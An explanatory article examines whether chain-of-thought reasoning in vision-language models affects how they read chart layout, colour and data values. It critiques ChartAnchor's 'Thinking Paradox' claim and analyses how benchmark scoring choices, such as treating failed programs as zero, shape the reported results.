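# Reasoning modes in vision-language models: effects on layout, colour and data reading

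## What does a vision-language model do when it thinks before answering?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so a user can ask it about a photograph, a scanned page or a chart. Many such models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer. This is known to help in mathematics and programming, but its value for interpreting images is less settled. One claim, from the 2025 chart benchmark ChartAnchor, is that thinking helps models with a chart's layout and type but not with its colours or data values. Judging this claim requires knowing what happens to the image inside the model, what thinking adds, and which comparisons could reveal an effect.

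### From a chart image to words

Suppose a user shows the model a bar chart of a company's sales, with bars at 40 for 2022 and 50 for 2023, and asks for the percentage change. An image encoder processes the chart first. In the common design, which Vo (2026) describes in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, typically 16 pixels a side, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes information between the vectors, so that each one reflects its square's surroundings as well as the square itself.

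A connector then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of features into one vector, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). With 16-pixel patches, a chart 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high would give 3,072 patches and, after merging, 768 visual tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 60 over 600 pixels, each square spans about three units of sales. The difference between a bar at 50 and a bar at 52 is smaller than that, so a vector has to encode it as detail within a square. To keep more of that detail, Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. The pipeline is still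 current, as the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of encoder, merger and language model on a newer Qwen backbone.

No visual token is the number 50 or the word "blue". The language model has to produce those, and it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a single stream in which some tokens are visual and the rest are text, with training that asks the model to predict only the text. If V stands for the visual tokens, x for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response, the probability of a whole response is

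p(y₁, …, y_T | V, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | V, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The chain-of-thought and the final answer both belong to y. Mechanically, thinking is more writing of the same kind.

V appears in every factor of the product, so the image stays available throughout. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for tracing what such models rely on, treats the input at each step as all the visual tokens, the prompt and the response so far. A model that has written "the 2023 bar reaches 55" could in principle draw on the visual tokens a hundred words later and correct itself. Models do attempt this. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such attempts visual reflection, and its examples include remarks about double-checking the image.

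But every factor also includes the earlier text. Once the model has written "55", that number is an input to every later step, just as the image is, and it is much easier to use in arithmetic. The formula does not determine which of the two the model follows when they conflict.

Rereading cannot recover detail that the encoder lost, such as the difference between two shades of green. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the encoder runs once and the reasoning then proceeds in language. The model can consult the visual tokens again, but they do not change. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the image in this process as a "static, initial context". Some newer systems get fresh visual input by cropping, zooming or drawing while they reason.

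### Reading the bars and computing the change

The sales question has a perceptual part, reading 40 and 50 off the chart, and a reasoning part, subtracting and dividing to get 25%, and either can fail without the other. A model that reads the second bar as 55 but calculates correctly will answer 37.5%. This is a perception error, which means a wrong reading of something the image shows, such as a colour, a count or a height. A model that reads both bars correctly but divides by 50 instead of 40 will answer 20%. A benchmark that checks only the final answer marks both as wrong and doesn't show which part failed.

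In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) place a third skill, grounding, between perception and reasoning. Grounding means attaching each label to the right mark. A model that measures both bars correctly but swaps the years will report a 25% rise as a 20% fall. They argue that people blame reasoning too readily for wrong chart answers. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B only on perception questions about bar charts, then gave it one-step calculation questions about rendered scenes of simple objects. Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 79.5%, compared with 63.2% after training on bar-chart calculations instead. Learning the expected answer format may explain some of the rise in both cases, but the format was identical, so it cannot explain why training on perception helped more than training on calculation.

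Errors by a stronger model show a similar but weaker pattern. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data through charts, includes a manual review of 120 wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perception accounted for 47.5% of them and reasoning for 42.5%, but most of the reasoning errors were in weighing evidence. Pure arithmetic slips made up 0.8%, so dividing by the wrong number, as in the sales example, is unusual for a model of this class. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) describes models that understand the task but misread a colour or a value, or pick out the wrong mark, and then carry the error into later comparisons.

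A model can also extract values from a chart correctly and solve the problem when given the true values, yet still fail when it has to do both at once. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested each model on the same chart questions in three ways: extracting the needed values from the image, solving the problem from the true values without the image, and answering directly from the image. Qwen3.5-9B extracted correctly 88.1% of the time and solved correctly 99.5% of the time, but only 65.6% of its direct answers were right. Across five models, between 40.2% and 75.6% of the direct errors were on questions where extraction and solving had both succeeded. Giving Qwen3.5-9B its own extracted values as text raised its accuracy to 90.6%. This is a good reason for a model to write down what it reads from the image before answering,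 provided that what it writes is correct.

A model's reasoning can include visual hallucinations, which are statements about an image that the image does not support. "The 2023 bar reaches 55" is a hallucination if the bar is a different height, whether the model misjudged the height or never used the image. If it didn't use the image, the number may come from a language prior, which is an expectation learned from text. For example, if sales usually rise in the company reports a model trained on, it might describe growth when the chart shows a decline.

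Developers treat this as a practical problem. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a training stage intended to remove "strong but flawed knowledge priors", with exercises such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces. The Qwen team also discarded mathematics problems from its reasoning data if a model could solve them without the image. A correct answer to such a problem doesn't show that the model used the image.

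### Prompts, modes and further training

Researchers use the word "reasoning" for several different setups and do not always distinguish them. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to think first and then answer, which Jin and colleagues compared with the instruction "Please generate the answer directly". Prompting does not change the model, and it works with any model that follows instructions. Direct answering means answering without written intermediate steps, and a reasoning trace is the text that a model writes on the way to a particular answer.

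*HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models with thinking modes, defines a thinking mode as a setting that controls how many tokens a model may use for its chain-of-thought before answering. Some models offer only on and off, while others offer several levels of effort. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, for example, that the Qwen3 language models reason inside a block set off by special markers. To switch thinking off, the software places an empty block at the start of the reply, and the model has been trained to answer straight after it. Both modes use the same weights, the model's learned numbers. *You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such models hybrid and lists Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Ovis2.5 among those that take images.

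Further training is a larger intervention because it produces a different model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, in this case ones with long chains-of-thought. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. The Qwen team released Qwen3-VL in separate thinking and non-thinking versions. They trained the thinking version on long reasoning examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 30,000 questions whose answers a rule or program could check. They also trained smaller models to learn from a stronger one, using only text and updating only the language model. The team found that this improved reasoning on tasks with images as well, so a model can get better at reasoning about images without any change in how it encodes them.

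These arrangements can give different results even in one model. On ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions, Wang and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at 86.68% when it answered directly, 78.64% with a step-by-step prompt and 75.12% in thinking mode. A claim that "reasoning" raises or lowers accuracy therefore means little unless it specifies the arrangement.

### What a comparison can show

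Many published tables compare thinking models with other models that answer directly. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because the models may also differ in size, image encoder and the charts in their training data. Any of these could explain a difference in scores.

Comparing a base model with its reasoning-trained version removes some of these differences but adds another, because the trained version has seen more data. Jin and colleagues compared five open models with the models they came from and found average changes between −2.3% and +1.6% over 12 kinds of task. The commercial Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained 6.3%. Jin and colleagues suspect that the open models trained too heavily on mathematics. If so, the changes reflect the choice of training questions at least as much as the effect of writing before answering. The same problem affects comparisons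 of the largest Qwen3-VL model with its thinking version, which scores higher on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images (74.6 against 66.5), but lower on OCRBench, a test of text recognition (875 against 920).

A better design gives both versions the same extra training. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) reports training Qwen3-VL models by reinforcement learning with thinking either always on or always off. The models that never thought did clearly worse overall. The best overall scores came from models that learned when to think, and the 8-billion-parameter one thought on only 37.73% of questions.

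The cleanest test runs the same weights on the same items with thinking on and off. In such tests, thinking sometimes raises scores and sometimes lowers them. Tan and colleagues found that thinking lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score on MathVision from 44.2% to 40.1% but raised the 4B model's from 65.9% to 68.3%. On a test of three-dimensional reasoning in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking lowered the same 4B model's score from 58.6% to 54.0% but raised the 27B model's from 53.4% to 67.0%.

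Even paired comparisons need care, because a low score in thinking mode may reflect unfinished reasoning rather than errors in reading the image. Small models often get stuck in loops or run out of tokens, and Tan and colleagues score a chain that never reaches an answer as wrong. They found that chains that end naturally tend to be accurate.

Models can still write out their reasoning when thinking is turned off. In their tests, Qwen3.5-2B wrote about 3,200 tokens per problem when answering directly, against 13,600 when thinking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in text-only models in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still produced words such as "wait" and "hmm" hundreds of times over a set of mathematics problems, while an older model without a thinking mode produced none. On/off comparisons therefore often compare more reasoning with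 less, rather than with none, and may understate the effect of reasoning.

Effort settings control how much a model thinks before answering. In *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on professional charts at default and raised effort. Eleven scored higher at raised effort. The median change across all 12 was a gain of 4.5 percentage points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 15.5. They attribute this spread to perception, arguing that a model cannot correct a wrong reading by deliberating longer. This is a plausible interpretation of the scores, but the comparison did not test it. The visual tokens remain in the input at every step, so a model could still correct a wrong reading if the encoder had preserved the detail.

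## Where does the claim about layout, colour and data come from?

The claim comes from *ChartAnchor*, a benchmark that researchers at Baidu and the University of Science and Technology of China released at the end of November 2025. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested 24 vision-language models on redrawing charts and recovering the data behind them. They noticed that models with thinking did well on layout and chart type but much less well on colours and data, and they named this the "Thinking Paradox". They suggest that reasoning may amplify hallucinations because a model that misreads a chart at the start can go on to rationalise the misreading.

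The scores show that colours and data are hard for these models, but ChartAnchor's design is poorly suited to testing whether thinking makes either harder.

### Two ways of copying a chart

ChartAnchor contains 8,068 charts of 30 types, ranging from 700 pie charts to 23 carpet plots. Each chart comes with its data table and the program that drew it. Li and colleagues started with about 230,000 charts, most of them from public sites where people share charts with their code. Another 12,000 came from four existing datasets that had no code, so the team generated programs for them and randomly varied the colours, fonts and line styles. A model can't get the colours right on those charts by assuming the plotting library's defaults. Automatic filters cut the collection to 48,468, and six human reviewers kept about one in six of those.

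The benchmark has two tasks. In chart-to-code, the model receives an image of a chart and writes a program to redraw it. Li and colleagues run the program and compare the result with the original. In chart-to-table, the model receives the image and the column headings, and fills in the rows. Only the first task has layout and colour scores, so the evidence for the "Thinking Paradox" comes mainly from redrawn charts. To score well on that task, a model has to both read the image correctly and write a working program.

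### What the scores measure

In ChartAnchor, layout means only the presence, number, size and arrangement of subplots, the separate panels of a figure. A bar chart of sales in 2022 and 2023 has one panel, so a model can get the layout right by drawing one panel of the right size, even if the bars are the wrong height. The chart-type score compares the kinds of visual element, such as bars, lines or pie slices, in the original chart and the model's. A model could probably get both layout and chart type right from a blurred copy of the image.

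For colour, Li and colleagues use CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to a person, and apply it to the background and axes as well as the data. When a chart has several colours, an algorithm pairs each colour in the copy with one in the original so that the total difference is as small as possible. Li and colleagues say that this keeps colours aligned with their meaning. But their description suggests that the pairing considers only the colours themselves. If so, a copy that swaps the colours of two companies loses no points, and the score measures whether the model used the right colours, which it could do without knowing which line is which.

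The data score treats a chart as a set of tuples, or short lists of values. A point on a line chart becomes the name of the line, the horizontal value and the vertical value. A tuple counts as correct only if every value in it is close enough to the true one. There are three levels of tolerance:

| Level | Largest error in a number | Largest error in a text label |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 0 characters changed |
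| Slight | 5% | 3 characters changed |
| High | 10% | 5 characters changed |

One of ChartAnchor's tables lists 63,000 for 2015. A model that reads it as 65,000 is 3.2% off, so it fails the strict level and passes the 5% level. On a chart without printed values, a careful person with a ruler would often fail the strict level too.

Suppose a chart has 10 true tuples and a model produces 9, of which 6 match. Its precision, the share of its own tuples that are correct, is 6/9. Its recall, the share of the true tuples that it found, is 6/10. ChartAnchor combines these in two ways:

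F1 = 2 × 6 / (9 + 10) = 0.63

IoU = 6 / (9 + 10 − 6) = 0.46

Intersection over union (IoU) here is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct tuples in the two sets combined. It is lower than F1 unless all the tuples match or none do. ChartAnchor reports IoU at the 5% level for redrawn charts and F1 for tables. A data score of 46 on a redrawn chart can therefore mean that the model recovered six points out of ten.

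The same misreading also lowers the score by different amounts in the two tasks. In a redrawn line chart, one wrong value affects only one point, but in chart-to-table the tuple is a whole row. The table with the 63,000 has five columns, so a model that gets four of them right and misses the fifth by 12% gets no credit for the row.

Two further scores cover text, such as titles and legends, and general visual resemblance. The overall score is the plain average of all six.

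Li and colleagues describe copies in which a model got one of these properties right and another wrong. Three models redrew a pie chart with all the right numbers, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, used a completely different colour scheme. InternVL3-14B wrongly turned a heat map into grouped bars, although the bar heights roughly matched the data. Colour and data are separate skills, and a low average on both doesn't mean models fail at them for the same reason.

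### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The table below compares GPT-5, the most prominent thinking model in ChartAnchor, with its predecessor, GPT-4o. The first three columns of numbers come from the published scores. The last two show each gain relative to GPT-4o's score and as a share of the gap between that score and 100.

| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
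| Layout | 80.73 | 92.30 | 11.6 | 14% | 60% |
| Chart type | 70.06 | 82.21 | 12.2 | 17% | 41% |
| Colour | 34.64 | 51.21 | 16.6 | 48% | 25% |
| Data | 35.85 | 46.55 | 10.7 | 30% | 17% |

In the table, GPT-5's colour score rose the most, both in points and in relative terms. By the share of the gap closed, layout improved most and data least. There is no neutral way to choose between these comparisons, because the scales measure different things. A colour score changes gradually as a shade gets closer to the original, while a data point that is 6% off scores no better at the 5% level than one that is 60% off.

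All four scores went up, which doesn't support the idea that thinking amplifies errors. This isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because better training could have hidden some harm from thinking.

To show that thinking amplifies errors, one needs the same model's score without thinking. ChartAnchor reports a low colour score of 51.21 for GPT-5, but thinking would have helped if the model would have scored 45 by answering directly, and done harm if it would have scored 58.

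Models that answer directly also show the pattern that Li and colleagues call a paradox. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model without a thinking mode, scored 82.08 on layout and 23.56 on colour, and InternVL3-14B scored 80.63 and 26.13. The gap between layout and colour was slightly smaller for GPT-5 (41 points) than for the older GPT-4o (46 points). Li and colleagues list weak colour and data scores among their findings about models in general. For colour, they suggest that image encoders may lose sensitivity to exact shades as they summarise an image, which would explain the low scores without involving reasoning.

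### Did the thinking models think?

ChartAnchor doesn't report results for any model both with and without thinking. The several Qwen3-VL models it includes are all Instruct versions, which answer directly. Adding the thinking versions would have allowed a much closer comparison than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The chart-to-code prompt asks for the program alone, "without any explanation or reasoning process", and the chart-to-table prompt also rules out explanations. A model with a thinking mode can still reason before it replies, but a model that reasons in its visible reply has to leave that reasoning out. The scores don't show how much reasoning came before any given program.

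Even GPT-5 may not have been tested as a reasoning model. Li and colleagues give one set of sampling settings for all models, including a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In a thread called *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message showing that a temperature of 0.2 is rejected and only the default of 1 is allowed. A table of settings in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists a non-reasoning version, gpt-5-chat-latest, that does accept a temperature. Forum posts are informal evidence, but these suggest that ChartAnchor either ran GPT-5 with settings other than those stated or tested the non-reasoning version. In the second case, the benchmark's best-known "thinking" result would not be evidence about the effects of reasoning.

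Li and colleagues ran each setting once, but on 8,068 charts. With that many charts and scores between 0 and 100, the standard error of an average is at most about 0.6 points. Chance can't account for a 16-point difference, but it could account for a one-point difference between two similar models.

The two most similar models in the benchmark, for this purpose, are versions of MiMo-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. One is labelled SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, and the other RL, for reinforcement learning. Both reason at length before they answer, so they are not a model before and after it learned to reason. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), the SFT version had already trained on large amounts of long chain-of-thought. During that stage, its average response on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, grew from 680 tokens to about 2,500.

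In the reinforcement learning that followed, Xiaomi rewarded not only correct solutions to mathematics and science problems but also accurate counting, locating objects in images and videos, and answers of the kind people prefer. The reasoning tasks made the model's reasoning chains longer, while counting and locating objects made them shorter. The RL version therefore does not necessarily produce a longer chain for a chart than the SFT version does.

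In Xiaomi's own results, the changes in chart accuracy from SFT to RL were small and mixed. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.7% on ChartQA. On CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, it rose from 54.4% to 56.5% on reasoning questions and barely changed on descriptive ones (87.0% to 86.8%). Any difference ChartAnchor finds between the two versions reflects the effect of this whole mixture of rewards on models that were already thinking.

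MiMo-VL may also have run out of tokens. Xiaomi allowed its models up to 32,768 tokens per answer on image benchmarks, while ChartAnchor's stated limit is 4,096. The average reference program takes up about 628 of those. If the limit includes the chain-of-thought, some of MiMo-VL's failures may come from unfinished reasoning rather than misread charts.

### Crashed programs and the structure scores

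A program that doesn't run produces no chart to compare, and ChartAnchor's results indicate that such programs usually score zero. The clearest sign is that the score for general visual resemblance closely follows the share of programs that run. InternVL3-2B's programs ran 28.97% of the time, and it scored 26.95. GPT-4o's ran 91.88% of the time, and it scored 86.88. We would expect this pattern if every crash scored zero and almost every working program earned a similar, high score.

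Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a resemblance score of 94.11, although only 78.60% of its programs ran. Its average couldn't be that high if crashes counted as zero, so it probably includes only working programs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a layout score of 82.08 with a pass rate of 67.59%, so its layout average must leave out some charts, or at least some crashes, that lower its other scores. This difference in what the averages include may explain part of the gap between its layout and colour scores.

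Counting crashes as zero also creates a bias in favour of structure. About 8% of GPT-4o's programs failed. If they had all worked and scored as well as the others, each score would equal its current value divided by the pass rate. Chart type, the structure score, would rise by 6.2 points, from 70.06 to 76.3. Colour would rise by only 3.1 points, to 37.7, and data by 3.2, to 39.0. These gains would come entirely from more reliable code, with no change in how well the model read the charts.

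This suggests a simple explanation for at least part of the "Thinking Paradox". If thinking helps a model write programs that run, it will raise high scores by more points than low ones. If every program ran, that would account for about half of the gain in chart type between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but less than a fifth of the gain in colour.

An experiment on training shows how large such effects can be. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) trained models to redraw charts using two kinds of reference program. They scored the models once with crashes counted as zero and once on only the charts where both versions of a model produced working code. With crashes counted as zero, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's combined text and colour score on a small set of box plots was 50.6 with one kind of training and 69.8 with the other. 68% of its programs worked in the first case and 88% in the second.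 On the charts where both versions worked, the scores were 76.4 and 80.0, so most of the 19-point advantage came from producing more working programs. In InternVL3-8B's scores for recovering values from the same box plots, the second kind of training led by 2.7 points with crashes included but trailed by 2.6 without them.

Li and colleagues run into this problem with DeepSeek-VL-7B, an older open model. They say it writes basic chart code that nearly always runs but captures almost none of the data, citing a pass rate of about 98%. That figure is from the table task, where the model only has to produce a table that a computer can parse. Its F1 there was 0.49% at the strict level, so the criticism is fair for tables. In chart-to-code, only 32.05% of its programs ran. Its colour score of 9.56 is far below GPT-4o's 34.64, but dividing each score by the model's pass rate gives about 30 and 38,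 so most of the difference came from code that crashed.

### Values that the image does not contain

Even a program that works can score badly on data when the model hasn't misread the chart. Niu and colleagues point out that drawing a chart often discards information. A box plot shows a median, quartiles and whiskers, which infinitely many sets of raw measurements could produce. A histogram shows how many values fall into each interval, but not the values themselves. Pie charts hide absolute amounts, 3D scatter plots hide depth, and contour charts show a surface only along selected lines. A benchmark that compares a model's raw values with the original ones is therefore scoring it on information that nobody could read from the image.

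In their main experiment, Niu and colleagues used two kinds of reference program. One contained the raw data, and the other contained only quantities that the chart displays, such as the height of each histogram bar. They compared the charts that the models' programs drew, so a model could score well without guessing the original raw data. On histograms where both programs ran, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.8 after training on raw data and 94.4 after training on visible quantities. The model could evidently learn to read the bars but struggled to invent a list of measurements that would produce them.

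The five chart types that Niu and colleagues studied make up 2,074 of ChartAnchor's charts, about a quarter. How much these types lower ChartAnchor's data scores depends on which values its software extracts for each one. Pie charts seem largely unaffected, since GPT-4o recovered their data with an accuracy above 0.8. The risk of lower scores is greater for box plots and histograms, because many plotting programs store the raw measurements, which the plotting library then summarises.

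Missing rows also lower data scores. In chart-to-table at the 10% tolerance, GPT-4o had an average precision of 60.42% but a recall of only 35.44%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 69.58% and 30.96%. Most of the rows these models wrote were correct, but the correct rows covered only about a third of the table. The prompt requires every value to be filled in, even if it has to be estimated, so leaving rows out is a failure. However, it is a different failure from writing 55 for a bar at 50. The "Thinking Paradox" concerns the second kind, in which a model commits to a wrong value and then builds on it. A single data score cannot separate the two.

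## Does switching thinking on change layout, colour and data differently?

ChartAnchor has no paired comparisons, but other teams have tested models with thinking on and off, or with different amounts of it, on redrawing charts, copying web pages and answering questions about colour. Their results don't support the claim that thinking generally makes colours or data worse. They better support a weaker claim, that thinking helps structure more than colour, though this depends heavily on how a team scores programs that fail to run.

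### Redrawing and editing the same charts

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *From Charts to Code*. Their benchmark, Chart2Code, has 2,186 tasks. In 719, the model redraws a chart from its image alone. In another 1,010, it also edits the chart, for example by adding a trend line, changing the chart type or splitting the chart into several panels. The team scored three models with and without thinking. They switched thinking on and off for two of them, the SFT and RL versions of MiMo-VL-7B that also appear in ChartAnchor. The third is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, whose thinking and non-thinking versions also differ in their training.

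Software scores each chart by inspecting the elements the program drew. For layout, it describes each panel by six numbers: how many rows and columns the figure's grid has, and the first and last row and column the panel occupies. A panel counts only if all six match the original. If a copy has three panels in a row where the original has two, no panel matches and the layout score is zero.

The software compares the colours of elements that have the same label, such as one company's line in both charts. A copy that swaps two companies' colours therefore loses points, though it probably would not in ChartAnchor. A copy with the right colours but a misspelt label also loses points.

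The data score partly measures structure, because it compares the positions and sizes of bars, lines and points. If a model redraws the earlier sales chart with bars at 45 and 55 instead of 40 and 50, both heights are wrong. But the bars' positions and widths can still match, so the copy could score about 67 out of 100 by the published definition.

The table shows how each score changed with thinking, in points.

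| Task and model | Programs that ran, without → with thinking | Layout | Colour | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 17.2% → 26.1% | −5.8 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Editing, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 30.4% → 30.5% | −0.3 | +3.2 | +2.2 |
| Editing, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 38.9% → 13.8% | −2.8 | +3.9 | +2.2 |
| Redrawing, MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.1% → 21.1% | +11.7 | +1.5 | +7.8 |
| Redrawing, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 51.7% → 41.0% | +7.6 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
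| Redrawing, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72.2% → 76.1% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The editing results conflict with ChartAnchor's claim. With thinking on, layout scores fell in all three pairs, while data scores rose in all three and colour scores rose in two. But the changes and the samples are small. MiMo-VL-7B-RL produced 174 working programs without thinking and 264 with it. If most charts score close to 0 or 100 for layout, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance could explain a fall of 5.8 points.

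In redrawing, the results for both MiMo-VL models fit the claim better. With thinking on, their layout scores rose by 11.7 and 7.6 points, while their colour scores barely changed. The larger rise is about three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. But that model's data score also rose by 7.8 points, and the Qwen pair barely changed on layout, colour or data.

The published tables contain some errors. Gemini 3 Pro's eight sub-scores for editing are identical to its scores on a different task. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's image-similarity scores for redrawing appear in two tables, with the thinking and non-thinking values swapped from one to the other, so they can't be used as evidence about thinking. The editing sub-scores of the three pairs do add up to the published totals.

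### Which programs run

Tang and colleagues evidently average these scores over only the programs that ran. With thinking, 13.8% of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's editing programs ran, yet its average layout score was 48.9. If crashes had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 13.8. The scores with and without thinking therefore come from different sets of charts.

In one extreme case, a small open model called Molmo-7B-D produced only one working program on a set of 36 tasks but scored 70.30 overall, higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which produced 36 working programs and scored 69.23. Tang and colleagues attribute Molmo's unusually high score to statistical bias from its very low success rate.

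The same bias can make thinking appear to help. Suppose that 60% of a model's working programs draw simple charts, which average 95 for layout, and 40% draw complex ones, which average 50, giving an overall layout score of 77. If thinking makes more of the complex programs fail, so that simple charts make up 85% of those that run, the score rises to 88 even though the average for each kind is unchanged. MiMo-VL-7B-RL's layout score for redrawing rose from 76 to 88 while its number of working programs fell from 310 to 152.

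Thinking could plausibly have this effect because a long chain-of-thought uses up tokens that the program needs. Tang and colleagues blame truncation for the Qwen thinking model's low success rate in editing, but they don't explain MiMo-VL's fall in redrawing. Across the six pairs in the table, the layout score rose in two of the three cases where fewer programs ran, and fell at least slightly in all three where more ran. Selection would tend to produce that pattern, though six pairs are too few to establish it.

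*IChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark of interactive charts, instead gives failed programs zero. Doing the same for Chart2Code means multiplying each average by the share of programs that ran. With this adjustment, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's layout score for redrawing loses the most points when thinking is switched on, falling from 33.0 to 18.6, although the unadjusted score rose. Its colour score falls from 17.5 to 8.9 and its data score from 22.4 to 12.6.

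For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, by contrast, counting failures as zero turns small losses in redrawing into gains of 2.4 points for layout, 1.0 for colour and 0.9 for data. Layout gains most simply because its average was already the highest, the same arithmetic that favoured structure in ChartAnchor.

Scoring a crashed program as zero fairly reflects what a user gets, since the program is useless, but it is a poor measure of how well the model read the chart. Measuring that requires a comparison like Niu and colleagues', limited to charts on which the model succeeded both with and without thinking. Tang and colleagues' averages can't be used to make this comparison.

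### New data and a second way of scoring

Chart2Code has another 144 redrawing tasks in which the model plots new data in the style of a reference chart. The data comes as a text table in 36 tasks and as an image of a table in 108. The model must read the colours and layout from the chart, but it can take the values from the table.

These tasks offer the best evidence that thinking helps layout more than colour. Layout scores rose in all six pairs, by 1.9 to 15.3 points, with an average of 11.4. Colour scores also rose in all six, by 0.7 to 5.3 points, with an average of 2.8. In four of the six pairs, more programs ran with thinking than without, so the gains are less likely to come from difficult charts dropping out. The samples are small, with as few as 22 working programs on one side of a pair. Changes in data scores ranged from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 15.4, too scattered to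 interpret.

Tang and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to compare each program with the reference program. Its scores for the editing tasks disagree with the rule-based scores, as these ranges across the three pairs show.

| Property | Change in rule-based score | Change in GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chart type | −2.8 to +1.8 | +12.9 to +17.2 |
| Layout | −5.8 to −0.3 | +0.2 to +7.6 |
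| Colour | −0.3 to +3.9 | +0.9 to +6.9 |
| Data | +1.2 to +2.2 | −1.3 to +1.5 |

Selection can't explain this disagreement, because both methods score the same programs. By GPT-5-mini's scores, thinking greatly improves the choice of chart type and does almost nothing for data, much as one would expect from ChartAnchor. Colour, however, improves about as much as layout. The rule-based scores for chart type hardly rise, perhaps because they were already close to 90 without thinking, which left little room for improvement.

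It isn't clear which method to trust. GPT-5-mini can give a high score to a sensible program that differs in detail from the reference, but it may also give high scores to code that looks careful. Tang and colleagues found that its scores for programs were usually far above its scores for the resulting images. In redrawing from the image alone, GPT-5-mini also gave data scores 4.0 to 14.3 points higher with thinking on, so the flat data scores in editing may be specific to that task.

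Tang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps with "procedural compliance", meaning following instructions and producing code that runs, but has an inconsistent effect on visual accuracy. The claim about visual accuracy fits their results. The evidence for better procedural compliance comes mainly from MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose share of working edits rose from 17.2% to 26.1% with thinking. The SFT version's share barely changed, and the Qwen model's fell by almost two-thirds. In redrawing, both MiMo-VL models produced fewer working programs with thinking.

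They also argue that thinking improves a chart's structure, citing MiMo-VL-7B-RL's gridline score in redrawing, which rose from 61.7 to 74.5. But this is the pair in which the number of working programs halved, so selection could account for much of the rise.

### How much thinking helps

*REChart* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that avoids some of these problems. It tested the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at three sizes. On the existing ChartEdit benchmark, the models had to edit a chart from its image without seeing the original code. Failed programs scored zero.

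The 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models produced almost the same share of working programs with and without thinking, so selection can explain less of the change in their chart scores. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.2 to 67.0, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 73.4 to 76.3. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.3 to 68.0, but its share of working programs also fell, from 84.9% to 79.1%. Dividing each score by that share gives 81.6 without thinking and 86.0 with it. The thinking version therefore drew better charts when its programs worked, although some of that improvement may again be because its programs failed on harder charts.

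Results on ChartMimic, another chart-to-code benchmark, depend on the scoring method, as they do in Chart2Code. ChartMimic uses fixed rules to compute a low-level score from text, layout, chart type and colour, and a model to give a high-level score by comparing the two images. In the task that combines a reference chart with new content, thinking raised the high-level score at all three model sizes, by 8.5, 2.6 and 11.0 points from smallest to largest. The low-level score rose by 6.5 points at the smallest size but fell by 1.8 and 5.4 points at the two larger sizes. Because the low-level score combines structure with colour, it can't show which of them changed.

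Liu and colleagues also varied how long the models could think, in an experiment that included Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Performance on ChartEdit typically rose with a moderate amount of reasoning and then fell at the longest setting, especially for open models. Comparing direct answering with the best reasoning setting somewhat favours thinking, because that setting is picked for its high score, but this bias doesn't affect the later decline.

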